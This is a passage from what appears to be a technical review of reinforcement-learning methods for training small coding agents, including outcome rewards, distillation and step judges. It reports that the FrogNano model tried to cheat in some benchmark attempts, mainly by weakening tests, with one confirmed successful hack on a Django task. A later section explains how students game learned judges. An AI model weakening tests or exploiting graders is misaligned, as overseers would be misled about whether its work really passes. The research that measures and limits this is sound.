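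The strongest support for rewarding outcomes alone is that the model checked its work more often after training. It ran some kind of check in 53.4% of attempts before training and 94.3% after the fifth iteration, although checking was not part of the reward. The team's data suggest a possible explanation. Among attempts at the same training task, those that passed were 8.1 percentage points more likely to include a test run after the last edit, so an update that favours passing attempts would also favour testing. But the untrained model already tended to inspect code, edit it and then verify the result, so RL strengthened an existing procedure.

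The team also gave each model several tries per task and counted the task as solved if any try passed. FrogNano's lead over the untrained model changed little as the number of tries increased to eight. If RL had only made the model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally, the lead should have shrunk.

The 61.5% may slightly overstate FrogNano's ability, because the team used SWE-bench Verified during training to decide when to move on and which version to keep. It used three other benchmarks only for testing. FrogNano scored 37.6% on the original SWE-bench Pro, which has 731 longer tasks in four programming languages, and 31.1% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 hard command-line tasks. It scored 47.3% on PatchEval-Verified, which has 230 real security flaws.

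Another project found a similar effect with a larger model from the same family. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that RL alone raised Qwen3.5-9B's score on SWE-bench Verified from 41.8% to 56.4% with about 6,000 training examples.

### How much the synthetic tasks contribute

To compare synthetic tasks with real ones, the FrogNano team trained the same starting model on about 300 real bugs that it solved only some of the time. It reached 48.0%, against 49.1% after the first 300 synthetic tasks. The synthetic tasks were at least as good as the real bugs, although a 1.1-point difference between averages of three runs is too small to show that they were better. With synthetic tasks, the team also did not have to search a large pool of real bugs for suitable ones.

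Both sets of tasks suited the model's level, so this comparison doesn't show how much calibration helps. The fifth iteration offers a hint, because the team's first attempt, with the same generator and target as before, brought weaker gains. They then used a stronger language model to write tasks and accepted any task with a p̂ above 0 and at most 0.5. The new tasks had shorter descriptions and were more varied, with bug fixes making up 40.7%, down from 85.2% in the first iteration. Progress resumed, but the team had changed both the difficulty and the generator, so either change could be responsible.

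### Habits lost along the way

FrogNano also lost some useful behaviour as training went on. Versions up to the second iteration often issued several tool calls in one step, such as reading two files at once. The rate of these parallel calls was 0.46% by the fourth iteration and 1.71% in the final model. The reward doesn't favour this habit, because a passing patch earns the same whether the model read the files together or one after the other, provided it writes the same number of tokens. Later versions also failed tasks that earlier ones had solved.

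In a separate experiment, the team tried to recover these habits by fine-tuning FrogNano on successful attempts by its own earlier versions. With extra examples from the second iteration, the rate of multiple calls rose to 17.7% and the average attempt fell from 53.5 steps to 36.6, but the score on SWE-bench Verified fell to 59.6%. A different mix, drawn mainly from the final version, raised the score to 62.3%. This approach no longer relies on outcome rewards alone, since it uses SFT and had GPT-5.6-Sol, a stronger model, write additional information about failed attempts. The team left it out of FrogNano itself.

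A model that learns from tests may also learn to cheat on them. A panel of language models judged that FrogNano tried to cheat in 2 to 3% of its attempts on the benchmark, most often by weakening a test. The scaffold undoes changes to the graded tests before scoring. The team reports that no attempt to cheat led to a pass, but an appendix to the report describes a passing attempt at a Django task as a confirmed and effective hack. A few such cases would barely affect the score.

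### When the scaffold is the problem

Before training, the FrogNano team first ran Qwen3.5-4B in the scaffold from *R2E-Gym*, which prescribes a detailed workflow, has a custom file editor with several functions and requires a special action to finish. The model solved only 8.3% of SWE-bench Verified, which looked like a severe lack of skill. About 96% of attempts reached the turn limit, often without submitting anything.

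The team then wrote a simpler scaffold called Leaf. Its five tools read, write and edit files, find files by name, and run shell commands. An attempt ends when the model replies without calling a tool. With no further training, the model solved 37.2% of the tasks when run in Leaf. MiniMax-M2.5, a much larger model, scored 66.5% in both scaffolds.

The new scaffold added 29 points, more than all five iterations of RL. A developer who had seen only the 8.3% result could easily have concluded that the model needed demonstrations of how to repair software, when much of its trouble came from the first scaffold's editor and its way of finishing a task. This weakens the case for demonstrations, though supporters could fairly reply that a few hundred trajectories might have taught the model to use the first scaffold.

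*Polar* (Xu, Zhang et al., 2026) ran the same model in four existing scaffolds and then trained it separately in each. The training used outcome RL on 293 tasks, with 16 attempts per task and no teacher.

| Scaffold | SWE-bench Verified before RL | After RL | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 3.8% | 26.4% | 22.6 |
| Claude Code | 29.8% | 34.6% | 4.8 |
| Qwen Code | 34.6% | 35.2% | 0.6 |
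| Pi | 34.2% | 40.4% | 6.2 |

The largest gain, 22.6 points, came in Codex, OpenAI's scaffold, and the smallest in Qwen Code, which Qwen's developers optimized for their own models. Even after training, the model did worse in Codex than the untrained model did in any of the other three. Xu and colleagues attribute the Codex gain largely to the scaffold's unfamiliar tools, so most of it probably reflects learning the interface rather than learning to repair software. The result still supports outcome rewards, because the model learned that interface from passes and failures alone.

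However, learning one interface may not help in others. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes how RL in a single scaffold can lead a model to depend on that scaffold's conventions, which is why KAT-Coder's developers train in several. To check for this, the FrogNano team tested their own model in mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold it had not used in training. Its score there rose 12.6 points, from 43.8% to 56.4%, so a little over half of the improvement in Leaf carried over. The rest may be specific to Leaf.

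Training in several scaffolds does not guarantee large gains either. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, trained the older Qwen3-8B on attempts from four scaffolds. RL raised the average score of a version already trained with SFT by less than one point, while average scores in the best and worst scaffolds differed by 7.1 points. Their setting was harder for RL than FrogNano's because the model solved only about 6% of the tasks and learned from a fixed collection of recorded attempts instead of making new ones as it improved.

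### What "without distillation" means

FrogNano's results depend heavily on its starting point. Sordoni and colleagues call Qwen3.5-4B their base model, but Qwen's model card lists post-training as well as pre-training, and its summary describes reinforcement learning "scaled across million-agent environments". The summary does not name a teacher or give the source of the agent training data. The FrogNano team suspects that Qwen3.5-4B was trained on sessions similar to those in Claude Code, whose tools Leaf imitates, but notes that the public documentation does not establish this.

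So nobody outside Qwen can tell from these documents whether the starting model learned to use tools by copying a stronger model. But it could already use them before the Microsoft team trained it, when it solved more than a third of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified. The much larger Qwen 3-32B scored 24.4% before its SERA training, though in a different scaffold. A model that solves more than a third of the tasks is not weak at them, even if it is small. FrogNano is therefore good evidence that outcome rewards can greatly improve a small model that already succeeds fairly often, but much weaker evidence about a model that almost always fails.

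The team claims only that, after the starting checkpoint, no stronger model supplied trajectories, actions, reasoning or patches for FrogNano to imitate. This differs from SERA, where the student copied all of these. But some of FrogNano's abilities may have come from the starting checkpoint rather than from its own trial and error. The same is true of R1-Zero, even though its base model had no post-training. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used in pre-training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly.

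Stronger models also helped FrogNano by writing its tasks and the tests that decided its rewards. Their ability limits which of these tasks it can train on, since TaskPilot accepts a task only if the model that wrote it can also write a patch that passes the tests. This restricts FrogNano less than imitation would, because it can find a different or shorter solution. FrogNano could also train on real bugs, for which human programmers have already written the fixes.

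Microsoft took the opposite approach with its earlier coding agents. It made *FrogMini-14B-2510* by fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on debugging trajectories from Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft reports 54.6% on SWE-bench Verified for FrogBoss, the 32-billion-parameter model in the same family. FrogNano scores about seven points higher with an eighth of the parameters, but it started from a newer generation of Qwen and used a different scaffold. Isolating the effect of the training method would require fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B on a teacher's trajectories in Leaf and comparing the result with FrogNano.

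## The case for grading each step of the model's own attempts

Some researchers accept the criticisms of both demonstrations and outcome rewards. Demonstrations mostly show situations that a strong model gets into, and a weak model soon ends up in different ones. A pass or fail at the end of a forty-step attempt doesn't show which step went wrong. These researchers propose letting the weak model attempt the task itself and giving it feedback on every step.

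In *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025), the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab compares training methods to ways of learning chess. Copying demonstrations is like watching a grandmaster, whose positions a beginner hardly ever reaches. Outcome RL is like playing without a coach and finding out only who won. The company prefers grading each step of the model's own attempts, as a coach would rate each of a beginner's moves.

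Copying a teacher becomes less reliable as tasks get longer. Suppose a student has a 2% chance at each step of doing something its teacher would never do. Over 40 steps, the chance that this happens at least once is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. After that, the student is in a situation its training data never covered, so it is more likely to make another mistake. Machine learning researchers call this compounding error.

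In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter coding agent on 491 successful trajectories from stronger models. Before training, the agent got stuck repeating the same action three times in a row on 39.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The demonstrations nearly halved that rate, but it was still 21.0% after training. Successful trajectories probably contain few such loops, so they give a student model little practice at getting out of one.

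The grade for a step can come from an expert's recorded action, a teacher model's token probabilities, or a judge trained to recognise good steps.

### Matching an expert's next action

Deng and colleagues at Google and UCLA introduced Supervised Reinforcement Learning (SRL) in October 2025. SRL rewards a student's next action for its similarity to an expert's. It turns a recorded solution with N steps into N − 1 exercises. Only the action gets a score, so the student doesn't have to reason as the expert did.

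The score is R = 2M / T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total length of the two actions. A standard Python tool finds M by taking the longest run of characters the actions share, then looking for more matches on either side.

Suppose the expert's next command was `cat validators.py`, which prints the file with the Django username bug. A student that writes `less validators.py` would see the same file. The commands have 17 and 18 characters and share 14, so R is 28/35, or 0.8. A student that writes `cat models.py` opens the wrong file, but its command still shares nine characters with the expert's (`cat` and the space after it, `l`, and `s.py`), so R is 18/30, or 0.6.

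GRPO compares attempts with one another, so training discourages the command with the wrong file even though it scores 0.6. In a group made up of an exact copy and these two commands, the rewards are 1, 0.8 and 0.6, and the advantages are about +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Training also favours the expert's wording over an equally good command, and a command better than the expert's would score badly if it looked different. Any output in the wrong format scores −1.

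With SRL, the student can learn from a task it never completes, because several attempts at one action will usually differ in how closely they match the expert's. SRL also needs no working installation of the software, since the score comes from comparing text. But every exercise begins from the expert's earlier steps, so the student doesn't practise in the situations its own mistakes would create, and SRL does little to reduce compounding error.

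Deng and colleagues first tested SRL in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 hard problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and averaged its scores over four competition-level benchmarks.

| Training | Average score in mathematics |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6% |
| SFT on the teacher's full reasoning | 16.6% |
| Outcome RL | 24.5% |
| SFT, then outcome RL | 17.4% |
| SRL | 27.6% |
| SRL, then outcome RL | 28.3% |

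SFT lowered the model's score by eight points. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting on a small set of long solutions. The model already solved about half the problems on the easiest benchmark before SFT, so its score had room to fall. The run that combined SFT with outcome RL started from a different fine-tuned model, trained on R1's final solutions without the reasoning. That model scored 16.3%, and RL added only about a point.

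SRL's own lead is small and slightly uncertain. Its published average is 27.6%, but the seven scores behind it average 26.9%, so one of the published figures must be wrong. At 26.9%, SRL would barely beat R³, an older method that scored 26.6%. R³ also uses expert solutions, but it starts the student near the end of one, gradually moves the starting point back, and rewards only the final answer. Several of the seven scores come from a single attempt at a 30-question exam, where one question is worth 3.3 percentage points.

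Further tests support scoring individual steps. When the team compared whole solutions with the expert's instead, the model averaged 25.9%, better than with outcome RL but worse than with SRL. SRL also depends on a filter that drops exercises where all the student's attempts earn nearly the same score. Without the filter, the model averaged 24.7%, practically the same as with no training. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that a student must already follow instructions well enough to produce coherent actions, or even step-by-step rewards become too sparse.

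### SRL on software repair

For coding, the team trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 5,000 trajectories from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, split into 134,000 exercises. The action to match was the command the agent sent to its tools. They then tested the model on SWE-bench Verified in Agentless-mini, a scaffold that first picks the files to change and then prompts the model for a patch.

| Model | Finds the files itself | Receives the right files |
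|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 3.2% | 5.8% |
| SWE-Gym-7B (SFT) | 4.2% | 8.4% |
| SRL | 8.6% | 14.8% |

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned SWE-Gym-7B on 491 trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Deng and colleagues say that comparing it with the SRL model is a direct and fair comparison between SFT and SRL because both models started from the same base, but the SRL model had about ten times as many trajectories and a newer teacher.

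The scaffold also put SWE-Gym-7B at a disadvantage. Pan and colleagues had trained it on trajectories from OpenHands, and in that scaffold it scored 10.6% on the same benchmark, up from 1.8% before training. That is higher than the SRL model's score in Agentless-mini.

The 4.4-point gap is 22 tasks out of 500, more than chance would normally produce. It could come from the training method, the extra data, the better teacher or the change of scaffold. A fair test would fine-tune the same base model on the same 5,000 trajectories and run both students in one scaffold. The experiment does establish that SRL improved on the untrained model, from 3.2% to 8.6%, though the trained model still fails more than nine tasks in ten.

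### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation deals with compounding error directly, because the student makes the whole attempt itself. The teacher then reads the attempt and computes the probability that it would have given to each token the student wrote. For the token xₜ₊₁ that follows x₁ … xₜ, the difference is

dₜ = log π_student(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ) − log π_teacher(xₜ₊₁ | x₁ … xₜ)

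The average of dₜ over text sampled from the student is the reverse KL divergence, which measures how far the student's behaviour is from the teacher's. It is called "reverse" because the average is taken over the student's text instead of the teacher's. Training uses −dₜ as each token's advantage and otherwise works like RL.

Suppose the student gave the first token of a wrong file name a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.006. Then dₜ is log 100, or 4.6, and an advantage of −4.6 pushes the student strongly away from that token. If the student gave a token 0.3 and the teacher would have given it 0.6, the advantage is +0.69 and the token becomes more likely. Each token gets its own score, whether or not the attempt succeeds or is even finished. The teacher only has to read the text, which takes much less compute than writing it.

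Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student, a 4-billion-parameter model, treated the question as pure arithmetic and got it wrong. The teacher heavily penalised the tokens that opened misguided lines of reasoning. It gave the wrong final answer little or no penalty, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier reasoning. In software repair, the teacher might likewise penalise the decision to edit the wrong file but not the rest of that edit. Outcome RL, by contrast, would give every token in the failed attempt the same negative advantage.

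The company calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the student is doing what the teacher would probably have done. But a student can still get a low value by reproducing the teacher's mistakes, since reverse KL measures agreement with the teacher, not whether the code works.

### What on-policy distillation costs

The method is popular largely because it takes little compute. Qwen's developers took a student model that had already learned from a teacher model's examples and improved it in two ways. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces their results on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition.

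| Training | AIME 2024 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on a teacher's examples | 55.0% | not reported |
| The same, then outcome RL | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave a better result with a tenth of the computing time. As with SERA's savings, this figure excludes the computing used to create the teacher.

Thinking Machines Lab then ran its own version with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 examples brought the model to 60% on the same competition, and on-policy distillation with about 77,000 prompts then raised it to 70%. The distillation took about 1.7 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, split almost evenly between teacher and student.

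By extending the trend in its SFT scores, the company estimated that the student would need about 2 million examples to reach 70%. Training on the additional examples would take 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, 9 times as many as on-policy distillation. Having the teacher write them would add 3.4 × 10²¹ operations and raise the ratio to about 30. Nobody ran this larger experiment, and the estimate assumes that SFT would keep improving at the same rate. That assumption favors SFT, so on-policy distillation could save even more compute than estimated.

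However, in both cases the student had first copied many demonstrations. Thinking Machines Lab notes that SFT can teach a student to write tokens it would otherwise never produce, while reverse KL works within what the student already does. If a weak coding model never runs a project's tests, the teacher has no test runs to approve. The cost figures therefore show that on-policy distillation is a good second stage, but they don't support using it in place of demonstrations.

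*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for on-policy distillation to succeed. The student and teacher must have compatible ways of thinking, and the teacher must have abilities beyond what the student encountered in training. A teacher can score higher than the student and still fail the second condition, for example if it is a larger model trained on much the same material. A first round of SFT on the teacher's trajectories might help with the first condition, since it would make the student reason more like the teacher.

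### On-policy distillation for coding agents

Software repair is a harder setting than mathematics because the student's actions have lasting effects. If the student deletes a function by mistake, every later test result reflects the deletion, and the teacher has to score a history it would never have produced. Its probabilities may be a poor guide in such cases. Scoring long attempts also takes a lot of compute.

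*SWE-OPD* (November 2026) tests whether the basic method works anyway. A small student attempts tasks in real codebases that it can run, and a larger teacher scores what the student wrote at each point. The experiments cover three teacher-student pairs, two sources of training tasks and three software benchmarks. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B improved from 35.9% to 39.4% on SWE-bench Pro with Qwen3.6-27B as its teacher. The training used no outcome rewards and kept unsuccessful attempts.

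This shows that a teacher's token scores can improve a coding agent. But the gain was only 3.5 points, and the student already solved more than a third of the tasks, so it wasn't the kind of weak model this report is about. The Agent Lightning project raised the score of the same model, Qwen3.5-9B, by 14.6 points with RL alone. It used different training tasks and an easier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, so the two gains don't show which method is better. A weak student would be a harder test of on-policy distillation, because the teacher would have to score attempts that are less like its training data.

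### Training a judge of steps

SRL needs an expert's solution to each training problem, and on-policy distillation needs a teacher whose token probabilities are available, which rules out many commercial models. A third approach trains a separate model, called a process reward model, to judge whether a step is good.

Early work on grading steps was in mathematics. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers for arithmetic word problems. According to *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), they found that training on final answers needed few labels but often produced unreliable reasoning, while feedback on steps greatly reduced the reasoning errors. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues collected a large set of step labels called PRM800K. *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues,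 2025) reports that process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision on a harder set of mathematics problems. However, Lightman and colleagues used their judge to choose among a model's finished solutions. This is less demanding than using it as a training reward, because the model doesn't adapt to the judge.

Step labels are expensive if people have to write them. Ye and colleagues found a way to produce them automatically for short programs. They divided a correct solution into lines or blocks, then had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite one part, sometimes to change its function and sometimes to preserve it. They labeled the new part good if the program still passed its tests and bad otherwise, so each label applies to one part of the program even though it comes from the outcome of the whole.

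They used these labels to train DeepSeek-Coder, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, in two ways. In one, they trained a small judge on the labels, and it scored each line of the student's own programs during RL. In the other, they used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no judge and trains the student on pairs of good and bad code to make the good version more likely relative to the bad one. The pass rates below are for APPS+, a collection of programming problems.

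| Training | Pass rate on APPS+ |
|---|---|
| None | 29.1% |
| SFT on correct solutions | 30.0% |
| StepCoder, the best outcome RL method compared | 36.1% |
| RL with the judge, line by line | 35.2% |
| DPO, line by line | 36.7% |
| DPO, block by block | 38.8% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that process supervision beats outcome supervision, but their table supports this only for DPO. The one version that graded the student's own attempts scored slightly below StepCoder. Ye and colleagues attribute this partly to the judge, which was right about 75% of the time. At that rate it would misjudge about five lines in a twenty-line program. DPO did better, but it trained on code derived from existing solutions, so it is closer to learning from demonstrations with some bad examples added. Its 2.7-point lead over StepCoder is also uncertain, because the StepCoder score comes from that method's own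 paper.

### How a student games a judge

A learned judge makes mistakes, and RL tends to reinforce outputs that exploit them, which researchers call reward hacking. Suppose a judge gives high marks to any step that mentions edge cases. The student sometimes mentions them by chance, and training makes those mentions more common, whether or not the code handles any edge cases. The judge's scores go up while the pass rate stays the same.

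Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior-GRPO*, limit the problem by counting the judge's score only when the program works. Their judge gives one score to the whole of the student's written reasoning instead of one per step, but the same safeguard could apply to step scores. The reward for an attempt is

R = Rᶠ + Rᵒ + Rᵒ · Rᵗ

Here Rᶠ is 1 if the attempt has the right format, Rᵒ is 1 if the program passes every test, and Rᵗ is the judge's score, between 0 and 1. A failed attempt with impressive reasoning, scored at 0.9, gets only the 1 for its format. A successful attempt with mediocre reasoning, scored at 0.2, gets 2.2. Good reasoning therefore can't make a failed attempt score higher than a successful one.

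The student model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, averaged 57.4% on four sets of programming problems with this method, compared with 54.9% with outcome rewards alone and 50.4% before this training. SFT on the same data lowered its average to 39.1%, a drop similar to the one SRL's developers saw in mathematics.

The group also tried a looser rule, which multiplied the judge's score by the share of tests passed. A program that passed six of ten tests and whose reasoning scored 0.9 would receive an extra 0.54. On one benchmark, the looser rule did consistently worse than the strict one over the first 500 training steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the judge's scores are unreliable for faulty programs and that the student exploited them. The lower results fit that explanation, but unreliable scores could also slow learning without any exploitation.

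The strict rule has a serious drawback for weak models. If all eight attempts at a task fail, every Rᵒ is 0 and the judge's scores drop out of the reward. The student then learns nothing, except from any differences in format, as with outcome RL. If all eight succeed, the judge can still separate good reasoning from bad, so the advantages are no longer zero. The extra feedback therefore goes to students that already succeed. A student that always fails could learn only from scores that don't depend on success, which are the easiest to game. *VeriGate* (2026) similarly describes the underlying trade-off as one between trustworthy outcome tests, which are hard to game but give little guidance, and learned judges, which give detailed guidance that may be biased.

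### Steps that a program can check

In arithmetic, a program can check steps against a reference solution, which avoids the need for a learned judge that the model could fool. Palandye and colleagues used this kind of check in July 2026 to compare rewards for steps with rewards for final answers. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. One version earned a reward for the final answer. Another earned a reward equal to the share of its steps that matched calculations in the reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. Three more versions mixed the two rewards.

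| Weight on steps | Weight on final answer | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 63.7% |
| 90% | 10% | 61.1% |
| 50% | 50% | 57.4% |
| 10% | 90% | 49.3% |
| 0% | 100% | 53.8% |

The student, the problems and the RL algorithm were the same throughout, so this is one of the few experiments that change only whether the reward is for the steps or for the result. The ten-point advantage for step rewards is large, but each version was trained only once, and the authors treat it as indicative. The dip to 49.3% may reflect a conflict between the two rewards, as they suggest, or variation between runs. The step reward also had more information, since it used the reference calculations as well as the answer.

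The models' arguments did not improve with their accuracy. On a sample of 45 problems, 22% of the solutions from the model trained on steps were logically valid, compared with 40% for the model trained on answers and 56% for the untrained model. The paper's abstract reports the opposite. The step-trained model's solutions also differed most from the reference in length, and sometimes repeated a step or strayed from the right calculation before returning to it. Because the check credited each correct calculation separately, it could encourage the model to write extra ones, even though the check itself was exact.

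Software repair has no equivalent of these reference calculations, because a programmer may reach the same correct patch by searching for a function by name, following an error message or reading the project's history. A program that compared an agent's commands with one reference list would mark good alternatives as wrong, as SRL's similarity score already does to some extent.

### Learning to judge steps from outcomes

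*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) trains a step judge without any step labels, which makes such judges cheaper to build. The judge reads a solution, reasons about it, marks each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the final result is correct. It earns a reward of 1 if that prediction is right, and its verdicts on the steps don't affect the reward.

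Training on solutions marked only as right or wrong still improved the model's step labels. With just 3,200 such solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model went from 60.3 to 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, where a judge must find the first mistake in a mathematical solution or confirm that there is none. It did better than a published judge with 72 billion parameters. RL probably reinforced checking each step because doing so is a good way to predict whether a solution is right. When the team had a similar model give its labels without reasoning first, training improved its step judgments by only 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning.

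They also derived a condition for when this should work. Let Z be the judge's written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and S what the model has worked out before it starts to reason. The information about the steps that the reasoning must contain is then at least

H(D | S) − H(e) − H(D | Y, S)

The first term is how uncertain the outcome is before the judge reasons. The second is the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate e, and the third is how uncertain the outcome would remain if the judge knew the truth about every step. Suppose the outcome starts as a coin flip, which has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the judge is wrong 10% of the time, which corresponds to 0.47 bits. If knowing the truth about every step would leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty, the reasoning must contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps. If it would leave 0.5 bits, that minimum falls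 to 0.03 bits.

The steps of a mathematical proof nearly determine whether its result is right. This may not hold for an agent that uses tools, because its attempt can fail when it leaves out a step, such as a search. Consistent with this, the same 4-billion-parameter judge improved only from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first wrong step on a benchmark of agent trajectories. The benchmark covered question answering and tool use, but not software repair. A judge that misses the first mistake about half the time would be an unreliable source of rewards for a coding agent.

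Training the judge can also go wrong. When the judge was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its predictions of the outcome improved quickly, but its step judgments peaked early and then got worse. Fan, Cong and colleagues suspect that it learned a shortcut for telling whether a solution was wrong without locating the mistake. A version that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning kept improving on both. Here too, a weaker model seems to need demonstrations before outcome rewards work well.

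Better scores on ProcessBench also brought little practical benefit in the one use the team tested. When the 4-billion-parameter judge chose the best of eight solutions to each mathematics problem, training raised the accuracy of its choices from 72.8% to 73.3%. A perfect judge would have reached 78.1%. The team did not use the judge to train a student model.

In software repair, learned judges have shown more value in choosing between finished attempts. Pan and colleagues trained one to predict whether a whole trajectory had fixed the bug, then used it to pick from sixteen attempts by their 32-billion-parameter agent. This raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 20.6% with one attempt to 32.0%. At least one of the sixteen attempts was correct on 42.8% of the tasks, so the judge captured about half of the possible gain. The agent was held fixed in this test, but if the judge's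 scores were used as a training reward, the agent would be learning to produce whatever scored highly.

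## Can a weak model learn from success and failure alone?

Outcome RL needs only tests, whereas grading a model's steps requires an expert, a teacher or a judge. But GRPO learns only from groups of attempts that include both passes and failures, and a model that nearly always fails rarely produces such a group.

### The arithmetic of mixed groups

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a task, and each passes with probability p, independently of the others. All eight fail with probability (1 − p)⁸ and all eight pass with probability p⁸, so the chance of a mixed group is

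P(mixed) = 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸

The success rate p falls quickly as tasks get longer. If a task needs ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.6, then p is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and 4.7% of groups are mixed. At 0.8 per step, p is about 10.7% and 60% of groups are mixed.

| Chance of getting each step right | p, ten steps | Mixed groups | p, forty steps | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
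| 0.6 | 0.6% | 4.7% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.8 | 10.7% | 60% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 34.9% | 97% | 1.5% | 11% |
| 0.95 | 59.9% | 98% | 12.9% | 67% |

Larger groups help but require more compute. If a model has a 0.6% chance of passing a task on each attempt, it would need about 115 attempts for an even chance of passing at least once.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that a single error makes the attempt fail. Coding agents can often recover from an error because they see an error message or a failed test. Suppose the model in the first row noticed every error and could retry the step once, again with a 0.6 chance of getting it right. Each step would then succeed with probability 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. Over ten steps, p would rise from 0.6% to 17%, and 79% of groups would be mixed.

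The forty-step figures are therefore too pessimistic for many real agents. FrogNano's starting model solved 39.4% of SWE-bench Verified in about 38 steps per attempt. If every error were fatal, it would have needed to get 97.6% of its steps right. More likely, many of its steps were optional and it repaired some of its mistakes.

An average success rate can also hide large differences between tasks. A rate of 0.6% could mean that p is 30% on one task in fifty and zero on the rest. Only 1.9% of groups would then be mixed, all of them on tasks the model can already do sometimes. Such differences occur in mathematics. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, 32 attempts at each problem in a large collection. It got at least one right answer on fewer than half of the problems.

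The team then assembled 256 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts at each. Its measured success rate on them was 0.57%, close to the rate in the ten-step example, so a long run of failures did not mean that success was impossible. Outcome RL on these problems raised the rate to 13.55%. A model that almost always fails can therefore learn something from success and failure alone, but its scores on problems it had not practised rose by only one or two points.

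Qu and colleagues also tried to get more successes by making the attempts more varied. They rewarded less predictable output, loosened GRPO's cap on updates, and rewarded groups for containing at least one success. None of these noticeably increased how many of the hard problems the model could solve, and the first two made its output increasingly random.

Even a group with both successes and failures may teach the model almost nothing if the successes are lucky guesses. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses a transformer at the start of RL on a long chain of operations. The model guesses the final answer correctly about one time in d, where d is the number of possible answers. But the update from these successes shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain, because a lucky guess gives almost no information about which steps to repeat. Software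 tests are harder to pass by luck, so a weak coding model's more common problem is having no successes at all.

### When outcome labels are nearly as good as step labels

Once a model has some successes, the training algorithm still has to determine which steps led to them, a problem called credit assignment. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove that under certain conditions, labeling every step doesn't make this much easier than labeling only the outcome.

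They start from a fixed collection of n recorded attempts, each labelled only with its total reward, and assume that this total is the sum of hidden rewards for the H steps. Their method finds step rewards that add up to the right totals as closely as possible, then gives these estimates to an ordinary RL algorithm. When the estimates are used to predict how well some policy (a rule for choosing actions) would do, the error is at most of the order of

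H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

Here |R| is the number of candidate reward functions and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C, the coverage coefficient, is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes an action in a given situation to how often the recorded attempts take it. If C stays small, the error grows only polynomially with the number of steps.

Whether C stays small depends on what counts as a situation. In the ten-step task, if the recorded attempts get each step right 60% of the time, a policy that always acts correctly takes each right action 1/0.6 times as often as the recordings do. C is then about 1.7, provided earlier choices don't affect the situation at each step. But a language model's situation is all the text so far, which at step ten includes the nine earlier steps, so C becomes 1/0.6¹⁰, or about 165. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that when every action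 adds a token to the text, covering each situation essentially means covering whole trajectories.

The other important assumption is that the total reward is the sum of the rewards for each step. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, confirm that outcome labels are not much worse than step labels when this holds. With outcome labels, getting within ε of the best policy takes on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts of H steps each, compared with a lower bound of H³/ε² for step labels. But if an attempt succeeds only when every step does, any method that learns from recorded attempts may need on the order of 2^H of them.

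For example, suppose each of H switches has one right position, and each recorded attempt sets every switch by coin toss. Any given switch is right in half the attempts, so C is only 2. But only one attempt in 2^H has every switch right, or about one in a trillion with 40 switches, and a failure doesn't show which switches were wrong. If each switch were marked right or wrong, a single attempt would be enough to learn all the right positions.

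A patch that makes nine of ten necessary changes usually scores 0, so hidden tests are more like the switches than like a sum. Software repair is more forgiving than the switches, because several routes can lead to a working patch and an agent can undo a mistake. Still, the theorem for summed rewards doesn't directly apply to software repair.

### How far back a result can be traced

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, studies another obstacle to credit assignment, which is that later events obscure the effect of an early step. Suppose a trainer wants to know from final results alone whether step t was good or bad, and that the later steps follow the same rules in both cases. With each later step, the two cases become harder to tell apart. If at most a fraction η of the difference between them survives each step, the number of results needed is at least

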